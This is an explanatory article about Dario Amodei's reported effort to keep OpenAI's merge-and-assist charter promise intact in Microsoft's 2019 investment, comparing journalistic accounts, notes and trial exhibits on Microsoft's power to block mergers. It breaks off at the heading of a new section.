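# Dario Amodei and the safety terms of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI

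## OpenAI before the deal: its charter, its need for money and the people involved

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and a year before the deal it had published safety promises. Dario Amodei, one of its research leaders, reportedly pressed during the negotiations for terms that would keep those promises in force after Microsoft invested. He resigned in December 2020 with six colleagues, and they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

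Most of the people who have since described this period have a stake in how it is seen. OpenAI released many of its early emails in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders. That case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. People at Anthropic compete with OpenAI for customers and investors. Emails and announcements from the time are more reliable than later recollections, although OpenAI chose which emails to include in its own timeline.

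### A nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11, 2015, it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman, who also ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher from Google, became research director. The founders said that donors had committed $1 billion and that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

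The donors gave far less than the $1 billion pledged. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. In a later reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On the day of the Microsoft deal, SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019) still described $1 billion as the lab's starting capital.

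Costs were rising for a reason Sutskever explained in emails to Musk in mid-2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published. A large computing cluster had once let a lab run many experiments at once but could not make any single experiment much bigger, so an academic group could still compete with Google. By 2017, engineers could combine hundreds of processors to run a bigger experiment in about the same time as before. Sutskever thought nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

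He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 processors. He also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Donors on the scale OpenAI had found could pay for the 5,000 processors but not for the years after that. OpenAI also bought computing on worse terms than many corporate labs, which, as Fortune (2019) pointed out in the week of the Microsoft deal, belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time.

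Amodei was among those arguing for scale. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay, the "Big Blob of Compute," which argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of size and that larger models are smarter. This account comes from a long report by Kevin Roose in The Atlantic of September 29, 2026, which 龙 summarized for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. According to the report, the essay pushed OpenAI toward large language models. Amodei later resisted commercial terms, but a lab that followed his research advice was going to need a very large funder.

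### Musk's exit

According to OpenAI's timeline, its leaders and Musk had agreed by the summer of 2017 that the next step was a for-profit company, but they then disagreed over who would control it. In September Musk proposed a board structure under which he would "unequivocally have initial control," though he expected that control to dilute quickly. A week later Brockman and Sutskever wrote back that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk replied within minutes that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

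At the end of January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." In its timeline, OpenAI interprets this as failure unless the lab merged into Tesla, his car company. But in the email, the only paths he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. He left the board in February. Fortune reported that OpenAI's public explanation at the time was that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. That may well have been true, but it left out the fight over control.

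The lab had lost its biggest initial donor, yet it was not about to run out of money. On December 17, 2018, Altman told Musk by email that OpenAI had enough for about two more years "even with aggressive growth." He also mentioned that he was working on a deal to move the lab's computing from Google to Microsoft. Nine days later, Musk said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." So OpenAI sought a corporate partner more because of the size of the models it wanted to train next than because of any immediate threat of closure. It also had no business to pay for those models. AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) recounts that when an interviewer asked Altman in spring 2019 how OpenAI would make money, he replied, "The honest answer is that we have no idea."

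### Amodei's position, and the idea of selling to governments

Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics, came to OpenAI from Google in mid-2016. The most detailed account of his career there is a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, most of them unnamed. According to the article, Amodei was research director while OpenAI was building its first GPT language models, and he became vice president of research only after asking for the promotion in 2019. Altman emailed the board about the promotion that November, four months after the Microsoft announcement, so Amodei was not yet a vice president during the negotiations.

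Amodei had no seat on the board. The directors OpenAI listed in March 2019 were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and five outsiders, including Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist married to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei's influence came from running the research and from the possibility that he would leave. Hagey and Jin report that after Musk's departure, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei later learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that the two promises conflicted, which helps explain why he might have wanted assurances in a contract a year later.

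Amodei's first known intervention on funding came in late 2017, while Musk was pulling back. Amodei had hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the lab might coordinate among AI companies and eventually between those companies and the US government. According to Hagey and Jin, the presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. That group includes Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea tantamount to treason and thought about quitting.

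龙 relays Roose's version, which is based on five people with knowledge of the plan. In this version, Brockman and Sutskever expected governments to eventually take AGI away from private companies on national security grounds. They reasoned that OpenAI might as well auction the rights in advance and use the money to build it. In December 2017 Amodei emailed both men and other executives to object. He argued that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy, and he insisted that the lab should aim to benefit humanity.

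OpenAI disputes the story. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. OpenAI had responded similarly to an earlier account in The New Yorker, calling the description "ridiculous" and acknowledging only that people had discussed high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. The New Yorker, which had reviewed documents from the time, reported that the plan was real and popular with executives. Jack Clark, a former OpenAI policy director who later joined Anthropic, described it to the magazine as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to pay because not paying becomes dangerous.

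In a July 2017 email that OpenAI itself released, Brockman told Musk that the lab's path had to run from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a "government project," with the date left as a question mark. So he was considering some kind of state involvement months before the presentation. The email doesn't mention a sale or an auction, and it fits OpenAI's "international collaboration" about as well as it fits the critics' version. Amodei's email is better evidence that something close to a sale was under discussion, because he was arguing against it at the time and had no rival company to promote.

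It is less clear how the plan ended. The New Yorker reports that executives dropped it after employees talked of quitting. The Atlantic reports that it lapsed because Microsoft invested, which would mean it lasted for a year or more. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) repeats The Atlantic's reporting without adding independent support. Whichever account is right, Amodei's complaint was about what a funder would get for its money, and he does not seem to have objected to raising large sums as such.

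### The charter

In April 2018, a few months after that dispute and Musk's departure, OpenAI published its charter, a one-page statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. Amodei contributed to the charter, apparently a great deal. Hagey and Jin report that he was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less, discussed it on a podcast.

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is a high bar, but the definition includes no test and leaves open which work counts, who measures the performance and who announces the result. OpenAI did not always use this definition. In his post on the Microsoft deal, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A machine might meet one description well before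 the other, since much paid work doesn't require mastering a field of study. This vagueness did little harm in a mission statement, but it became a practical problem once a commercial agreement used AGI as a boundary.

The main commitments are these:

- OpenAI will use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and will avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.
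- Its primary fiduciary duty (the duty to put someone else's interests first) is to humanity, and it will work to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, even though it expects to need substantial resources.
- It will do the research needed to make AGI safe and promote that research across the field.
- If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it.
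- It will stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the view that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.
- It will cooperate with other research and policy institutions, and will publish most of its research for now, though it expects safety and security concerns to reduce this over time.

These commitments are in tension. Staying at the cutting edge meant buying computing power on the scale Sutskever had described, and whoever paid for it would gain an interest in how OpenAI deployed the results. OpenAI plainly expected this, since its charter puts the need for resources and the promise about conflicts of interest in the same sentence. But the charter contains no procedure for enforcing its promises and names nobody who could complain of a breach. The promises would bind an outside company only if someone wrote them into a contract.

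OpenAI has since issued a newer statement, *Our principles*, which emphasizes society adapting to each new level of AI capability as it arrives. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the 2018 charter is full of "we commit" and "we will," while the 2026 statement consists more of recommendations to governments and the wider industry.

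### The capped-profit company and the Microsoft announcement

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The company could raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake. Investors' returns were capped at a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Altman, who had stepped down from Y Combinator earlier that year, became chief executive. Brockman was chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever was chief scientist. About 100 people worked at the company.

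In the March announcement, OpenAI also said it planned to focus exclusively on developing new technology, with no commercial products, and hoped to work out how to produce a return only once it had created safe AGI. That plan changed within four months, when Microsoft became its commercial partner.

Microsoft (2019) and OpenAI announced in a joint press release on July 22 that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies would build new supercomputing technology on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and OpenAI would move its own services there. Microsoft would also become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new AI technologies. In a post for OpenAI (2019) the same day, Brockman went a little further and called Microsoft the lab's exclusive cloud provider. He wrote that the obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, but that doing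 so would have changed the lab's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead.

Both chief executives talked about safety. Altman called it "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely" and that its economic benefits be widely distributed, and said he was excited about how deeply Microsoft shared this vision. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of making AI available to everyone "while always keeping AI safety front and center." The release also called the companies' shared principles on ethics and trust a critical reason for the partnership. None of this committed either company to anything specific. The release mentions the charter in its closing description of OpenAI, but neither it nor Brockman's post explains what would happen if the charter and Microsoft's interests conflicted. Brockman's phrase "pre-AGI" is the only visible sign of a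 limit on what Microsoft was getting.

In October 2019, after Microsoft's billion was announced, Altman told a technology conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019). Microsoft could therefore expect OpenAI to ask for more money, and to reopen the terms when it did. The 36-page agreement behind the announcement became public only in May 2026, as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*.

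## What Amodei did in the negotiation, and how well it is documented

The 2019 contract shows what Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to, but not who asked for each term or who gave way. Most of the evidence about Amodei's role comes from journalists. Karen Hao covered it in a book in May 2025, The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker published long articles in March and April 2026, and Kevin Roose followed in September. Hao, The New Yorker and Roose all report that Amodei came to believe Altman had misled people inside OpenAI about the deal. The Wall Street Journal explains Amodei and Altman's falling-out without mentioning Microsoft. None of the four accounts shows Amodei negotiating with Microsoft; he makes his demands to Altman, who deals with the company.

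### What Amodei's group learned after signing

In her history of OpenAI, Hao writes that Amodei and his allies found out only after the signing how much Altman had promised Microsoft, especially in access to OpenAI's technology. She presents Altman's lack of openness about the deal as one reason Amodei turned against him. Another was that Altman seemed to Amodei to compulsively tell people whatever would win their agreement, so that they discovered the truth too late to act on it. A disagreement about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization underlay both. Amodei took it very seriously and thought Altman and the other executives did not.

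Hao's claim is about a group of people and access to technology, while the accounts published in 2026 are about Amodei himself and a different term of the contract.

### The ranked list and the June confrontation

The fullest account of what Amodei asked for is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 16,000-word New Yorker article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The article covers much more than Microsoft. When Farrow and Marantz discussed it with the law professor Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), the conversation centred on possible fraud, safety at OpenAI and national security. For the period of the deal, they had notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Tech Brew reports that they drew on more than 200 pages of these notes, as well as on memos that Sutskever compiled later.

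Amodei had argued for the charter's merge-and-assist commitment, a promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. During the Microsoft talks he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this commitment at the top. Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that the contract now let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger.

*OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes The New Yorker's account of what happened next. Amodei raised the matter with Altman, who told him the contract had no such provision. Amodei showed him the passage and read it aloud, then made another colleague confirm to Altman directly that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. The charter also has commitments on harmful uses, safety research and cooperation with other institutions, and a power over mergers does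 not affect most of them, so the figure is best read as a measure of how much this one commitment mattered to him.

Altman told The New Yorker that he doesn't remember the confrontation. The magazine reported this as a fact about his memory, and thezvi fairly objected that all anyone can report is that Altman *claims* not to remember. Saying he doesn't remember the confrontation is much weaker than denying it happened. Neither thezvi nor Tech Brew mentions a separate response from OpenAI on this point.

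Both writers give only the first item on the list. It is unclear what else Amodei asked for or whether Altman agreed to any of it. Neither writer names the colleague who confirmed the provision, although that person would be the best witness to the scene. The story implies that Amodei had seen at least part of the draft contract by June, before the companies announced the deal on July 22, though he may have had no hand in drafting it.

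Amodei had tried to attach conditions to OpenAI's business before. In 2018 he proposed a rule for its planned for-profit arm that would have required any company or government wanting access to AGI to respect democratic and human rights norms. Other managers objected that OpenAI was in no position to judge who met such a standard, and the proposal failed. This account comes from The Information's August 2026 profile of Amodei, available in Chinese translation in Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). The ranked list looks like a second attempt to set such conditions, this time using a promise that OpenAI had already published and so could less easily disown.

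### Whether Microsoft refused the term

Roose covers the same dispute in *The AGI Chronicles*, which *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) described as new in October. Roose's September article in The Atlantic came from the same reporting. Two Chinese writers' summaries of the article differ on what happened between Amodei and Altman.

In 龙's account, Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no right to veto a future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way for OpenAI to carry out merge-and-assist. Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept this. Amodei was convinced that Altman was lying, and that he had either given way to close the deal quickly or never raised the matter with Microsoft.

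The other summary, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), gives Amodei's account, in which Altman first promised to take care of the demand, then failed to get it into the contract, and left Amodei with the false impression that he had talked it through with Microsoft. Altman again replies that he does not remember the dispute. 量子位 concludes that nobody can now say for certain how the contract was negotiated.

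The summaries can be reconciled, since Altman could have promised to raise the matter and later reported that Microsoft had said no. The order of events in 量子位 may be unreliable, because the article puts a quarrel over GPT-3's first customers before Microsoft's 2019 investment, and OpenAI did not release GPT-3 until 2020. But The New Yorker also reports the early promise, which makes it more believable.

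Roose presents the Microsoft dispute as one of several incidents, none of which would have made Amodei resign on its own. Another was a quarrel over the list of customers approved to test GPT-3. Amodei had asked Altman for the list, and Altman sent him one, but Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman never mentioned.

According to 量子位, Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs, but it is less clear what these sources establish about this exchange. An email from Altman saying that Microsoft had refused would be strong evidence that he told Amodei so, but neither summary mentions one. Even that email could not settle whether Altman had actually asked Microsoft.

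### Accounts that leave the deal out

The Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished, traces the rift between Altman and Amodei from 2016 to the end of 2020 and never mentions Microsoft. Hagey and Jin describe fights over power and credit, most of them involving Brockman. The fights go back to 2017, when Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's important contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. Later, as OpenAI's work on language models took off, Brockman wanted to join it and Amodei wanted to keep him out. Amodei's sister Daniela, who was helping to lead the project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in.

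*Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026) also highlights how personal the break appears in the Journal's reporting. Hagey and Jin's detailed history of the falling-out leaves out the contract. The omission doesn't contradict The New Yorker, but it is a reason to be wary of treating June 2019 as the turning point.

Amodei's promotion to vice president supports the same conclusion, since it came about five months after the confrontation that The New Yorker describes. In his email to the board, Altman promised Amodei publicity equal to Brockman's and Sutskever's, and reported that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in." It would be odd for Amodei to make this bargain with someone who had just betrayed most of the charter.

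Still, people do stay in jobs to keep their influence, and there are signs that Amodei was already pessimistic. According to 量子位, he wrote in a 2019 email to colleagues that OpenAI's safety gains might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override them. He also considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that year.

The New York Times published a profile of Amodei in November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. He declined to be interviewed. APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) summarizes the profile and, like Hagey and Jin, focuses on Brockman. Two people familiar with the events recalled that Amodei repeatedly threatened to leave unless Altman kept Brockman away from the GPT work. APPSO does not mention the Microsoft deal in its account of the OpenAI years.

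One story from just before the negotiation bears on how colleagues might have received a list of safety demands. In December 2018 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, went to Altman to argue that Amodei should not become the company's chief ethics officer. Achiam thought people with differing views, ideally including outsiders, should share ethical oversight, so that the head of research would not be setting rules and then judging whether he had followed them. The disagreement became a heated argument in person, in which Amodei raised his voice and insisted nobody was better suited to the job.

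Seven people who had worked with Amodei told The Information something similar. In Z Finance's translation, they said he kept trying to gain more control over the technology he and his colleagues were building. One former executive compared the safety team to a priesthood. These accounts suggest why Altman might have treated the list as one more demand from a difficult colleague. They don't make Amodei's demand about mergers unreasonable, since the term would have limited Microsoft and given him no new authority.

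The same former executive, whom The Information does not name, said Amodei's side also delayed Microsoft's investment by months, because the safety team worried in 2019 that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not finished training, might already be AGI. That worry could plausibly have delayed the deal, since Brockman had described the technology OpenAI would license as "pre-AGI." If OpenAI had already built AGI, it might have had little to license.

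However, the claim rests on the account of one executive, who was evidently irritated with the safety team. The dates also fit poorly. A delay of months before the July 2019 announcement would put the worry in the first half of that year, long before GPT-3 came out. Z Finance's introduction says that OpenAI had not yet begun to train the model, while the translated article says that training was unfinished. The executive may be right that safety concerns slowed the deal but wrong about which model caused them.

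### Whether Altman told him or he found out

The New Yorker reports that Amodei discovered Microsoft's power over mergers in the text of the contract. 龙, summarizing Roose, says Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the protection he wanted. These accounts can both be true if Altman first agreed to Amodei's demand, Amodei then found the provision in June and confronted him, and Altman, after a colleague confirmed that the provision was there, explained that Microsoft had insisted on it. No reporter gives this sequence. It is a reconstruction, but it fits the accounts better than the reverse order. If Altman had already admitted that Microsoft refused, Amodei would have had less reason to be shocked in June, and Altman would have had little to gain by denying what both of them knew.

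The order also matters for judging Altman. The contract is 36 pages long and lawyers often add terms late, so a chief executive who had not read the latest draft might deny in good faith that it had a particular provision. If that happened, Altman was careless about a promise to one of his most important researchers, but he was not lying about the text. That explanation is much harder to accept if he had already argued the point with Microsoft and lost. Amodei assumed that Altman was lying, which was easy for him to believe because of the grievances he had by then.

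The two accounts have a smaller mismatch over what Altman failed to deliver. 龙 describes a missing clause that would have forbidden Microsoft to interfere in a merger, while The New Yorker describes an added power to interfere. The second is worse for the charter, because a contract can lack the protective clause and still give Microsoft no power to interfere. Summaries of long articles often lose distinctions of this kind, so the mismatch may come from the retelling rather than any real disagreement between Roose and The New Yorker.

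June was before the announcement, and "as the deal was closing" suggests that the companies had not yet finished. Hao places the group's discovery after the signing. These dates need not conflict, because Hao is writing about a different discovery, concerning promised access to technology. Amodei could have read the merger provision in June and learned with his allies some weeks later how much else Altman had given away. In that case, he had either seen only part of the contract in June or concentrated on the part he cared about most.

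If he did know before the signing, he had some chance to fight the provision. None of the accounts describes him winning a change to the text or taking the matter to the board, although his brother-in-law Holden Karnofsky was a director. A threat to resign was probably his strongest leverage. He is not reported to have made one over this provision, though he was apparently willing to do so over Brockman.

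Amodei probably relied on Altman to learn what Microsoft would accept. He suspected that Altman had never raised his demand, which he could easily have checked if he had been talking to Microsoft's negotiators. He may still have met people from Microsoft during those months, but the known evidence supports describing him only as an influential employee who pressed his own chief executive for terms, not as a negotiator. Microsoft's negotiators would know whether Altman raised the demand, but none of the reports on the dispute quotes them.

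Amodei has said little in public about the negotiation. In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in November 2024, he denied that his group had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal, though he acknowledged a lot of discussion inside the company about how to do the deal. He was explaining his departure and did not describe any talks with Microsoft. His answer fits the Journal's history of the rift fairly well. It also fits The New Yorker's account if the confrontation was one cause of distrust and not the reason he left.

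### Amodei's notes as evidence

Amodei wrote his notes while he worked at OpenAI, before he founded Anthropic, so he was not writing them to help that company. That makes them better evidence than anything he might say now, but they are still the private record of one party to a quarrel. 龙 reports that Amodei began to write down the moments when he believed Altman had misled him. Someone who keeps that kind of record will tend to leave out the times the other person kept his word, and may mistake an honest error for a lie.

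It is also unclear how much of the June scene comes from Amodei's notes. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei "recalled" the remark about the charter, which suggests he was relying on memory, whereas the article explicitly cites his notes for a later confrontation. A note written that week would be much stronger evidence than a recollection from 2026.

Amodei's working habits may explain why other copies of the ranked list are hard to find. According to the profile that Z Finance translates, he often wrote memos at home on a computer with no network connection, then printed them and handed them to colleagues instead of sharing an online document. If he delivered the list this way, OpenAI's own files might contain no trace of it. This is a guess, but the possibility makes the absence of an electronic copy weak evidence against him.

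Other people have confirmed parts of what Amodei complained about. In 2018 he was alarmed by Altman's promise that Brockman and Sutskever could remove Altman as chief executive, which Amodei saw as sinister. All three men acknowledged the promise to The New Yorker but disagreed about what it meant. Brockman called it informal and said that Altman had offered it unprompted, over his and Sutskever's objections.

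The later confrontation can be checked more closely because there are several versions of it. Altman summoned Amodei and his sister Daniela and accused them of plotting against him, saying he had heard this from a senior executive. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. The New Yorker bases its account partly on Amodei's notes and partly on a person briefed on the exchange. Hagey and Jin, in To Vima, tell nearly the same story and add that the supposed plot was to encourage colleagues to send the board negative feedback about Altman. Altman told The New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the siblings only of "political behavior."

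Altman's reply confirms that the meeting took place and that he accused them of something. The notes therefore seem reliable about what happened, but more open to dispute about exactly what was said. The agreement between the two publications is weaker evidence than it seems, since both may have spoken to the same few people, including friends of the Amodeis. But the scene closely resembles the June one. In both, Altman denies something and a third person contradicts him to his face. Either Altman behaved this way when confronted, or Amodei had learned to look for this pattern.

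Notes and company records conflict on how Karnofsky voted on the capped-profit conversion. The New Yorker reports that he objected because he thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit, and that notes from the time record him voting against it. OpenAI gave the magazine the official minutes, which record an abstention, and said several employees remembered it that way. According to the article, a lawyer for the board had warned that a dissenting vote might prompt an investigation of the new structure. OpenAI provided a document to support its account of Karnofsky's vote, but the only reported reply about the June confrontation is that Altman doesn't remember it.

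Farrow and Marantz tested what people told them. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview about the article, they said they had spoken to more than 100 people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. They also spent months investigating damaging rumours about his private life that rivals were spreading, some through intermediaries paid by Musk. They found no evidence for the most serious rumours and said so in print. This is reassuring because it shows that they didn't publish whatever Altman's enemies told them.

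Marantz told WNYC Studios that there was no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small episodes that persuaded people like Sutskever that they could not trust Altman. Sutskever and Amodei were never close friends, which gives their similar conclusions some weight. But Sutskever compiled his memos in 2023, and the reports do not say that he confirmed what happened in June 2019. Even thezvi, who has no sympathy for Altman, thought that the article was mostly fair but written in a style of journalism that makes things look suspicious.

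Farrow's view of Altman is milder than Amodei's. He told WNYC Studios that he did not see Altman as especially Machiavellian. He described Altman as someone who works out what the other person wants and says he wants it too, and he said Altman had talked about the downsides of being a people pleaser. On this reading, Altman may have agreed to protect the merge-and-assist commitment to please Amodei, and then agreed to a power over mergers to please Microsoft. Altman need not have planned to deceive anyone, though Amodei would have ended up with the same contract.

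Both men have strong reasons to want their version believed. Anthropic markets itself partly as more trustworthy than OpenAI, a strategy its staff describe as making the company the "healthy alternative," according to Hagey and Jin in To Vima. Amodei has called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in internal messages. 龙 reports that OpenAI employees privately describe the Amodeis as power-hungry people who make a show of their virtue. The two sides also agreed in 2020 not to disparage each other in public, which may be one reason so much of the story comes from notes and unnamed acquaintances.

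Amodei probably asked Altman to protect the merge-and-assist commitment and felt deceived when the contract gave Microsoft a power over mergers. Two teams of reporters with many sources reported this, and Altman has not denied it. The details of the confrontation are less certain. The published evidence can't settle whether Altman knew about the provision when he denied it existed.

### The contract as a trial exhibit

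Until the contract was released as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, all accounts of this dispute described a text that the public could not read. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) covers one line of the contract, the definition of AGI, which repeats the charter's wording except for a change to the singular.

Somebody put language from the charter into the contract. There is no evidence that it was Amodei, although he had contributed to the charter and was pressing Altman to preserve it. OpenAI's lawyers could have copied the definition simply because it was the only one the company had published.

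The text of a contract can show that a power existed and how far it extended, but not what Altman promised Amodei beforehand or what Altman said when Amodei read the provision to him. Establishing that would require emails or testimony, which the lawyers in the case had little reason to look for. They chose their exhibits to argue over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission and its obligations to Musk. Amodei was not a party, and neither side needed to prove who had told him what in June 2019.

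## The promise to help a safer rival, and Microsoft's power over mergers

The name "merge-and-assist" overstates the promise, because the word "merge" does not appear in the charter. OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do," it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Assisting could mean merging with the project or just lending it a few researchers. The damage Microsoft's power over mergers did to the promise depends largely on which kind of help a rival would have needed.

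A project qualifies only if it shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and looks likely to reach AGI first. OpenAI gave a number only for how close the project must be, and only a rough one. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years," with the details settled case by case. OpenAI did not explain how to recognise shared values or who would estimate the odds. Estimating them from outside would be hard because labs keep much of their most advanced work private. It is also unclear what should happen if OpenAI put the rival's chances at 60% and its own at 70%, since the rival would have met the trigger but might not reach AGI first.

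OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety work. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and thinks its system needs six months of testing. If it runs the tests, the rival overtakes it. The rival has the same reason to skip its own tests, even if both labs would prefer that everyone tested. If the rival promises to stop competing, and the leader believes it, the leader can take the six months to test. If a third lab is close behind, that promise isn't enough. The rival's help then matters too, because its researchers and computers can extend the leader's lead over the other labs.

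To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to give up the race just when AGI looked near, which is also when its investors would least want it to. OpenAI's charter says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, but that would be no consolation to Microsoft.

OpenAI was still citing the commitment in public in early 2023. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the commitment and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. By then, Microsoft had held its power over mergers for more than three years.

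### What Microsoft could refuse

The clearest evidence that Microsoft could block a merger is an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which the Seattle technology news site GeekWire described in a history of the partnership based on court documents. According to the memo, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions," including changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions to its partners, and any merger or dissolution.

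The memo's date supports part of Amodei's story, since somebody at OpenAI had written down Microsoft's power over mergers in the same month that Altman reportedly denied it existed. But it is unclear who wrote or read the memo, so it doesn't show what Altman knew.

GeekWire traces Microsoft's power over mergers to the partnership agreement of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company. That agreement was separate from the 2019 contract. Under it, a major decision such as a merger needed the approval of limited partners (investors who don't run the business) who had together contributed more than half the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so no merger could pass without its consent.

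If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, other investors had put in about $176 million. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's power to block mergers by raising about $824 million more from others, which would have brought Microsoft's share below half. Instead it went back to Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023.

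*Musk's Lawyers' Ill-Advised Attack on Microsoft's Decision Rights*, AIChief's digest of The Verge's trial coverage, puts Microsoft's share of the investment above 90%. The two figures may refer to different dates, but either would have given Microsoft a veto.

Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026) describes the right more narrowly, as a right to participate in "major decisions" that affected Microsoft's commercialization of the technology. Under that wording, Microsoft might not have been able to block a merger that left its licence untouched. But GeekWire's version is more likely to be right, because the memo explicitly lists mergers and Piedmont Exedra's description is a one-line summary in a news report.

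The clause's wording does not seem to be public. Press coverage of the 2019 contract has concentrated on its definition of AGI, and it is unclear whether that document contains a merger term. The wording matters because lawyers can soften a veto, for example by requiring the investor not to withhold consent unreasonably or by exempting certain transactions. An exemption for mergers that the board considered necessary under the charter would have given Amodei most of what he wanted, but reports of his reaction suggest that the clause did not include one.

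The approval right gave Microsoft leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to convert the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year, so Microsoft could have held up that money by withholding its approval.

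Microsoft consented to the conversion. It received about 27% of the new company and a commitment from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services, but gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work. It is unclear how much of this Microsoft gained through its veto, because the two companies were renegotiating nearly everything at once. Wetter also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and no role. That was true of OpenAI's board, where Microsoft had no seat, but the conversion still required Microsoft's approval.

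### A rival with a 60% chance

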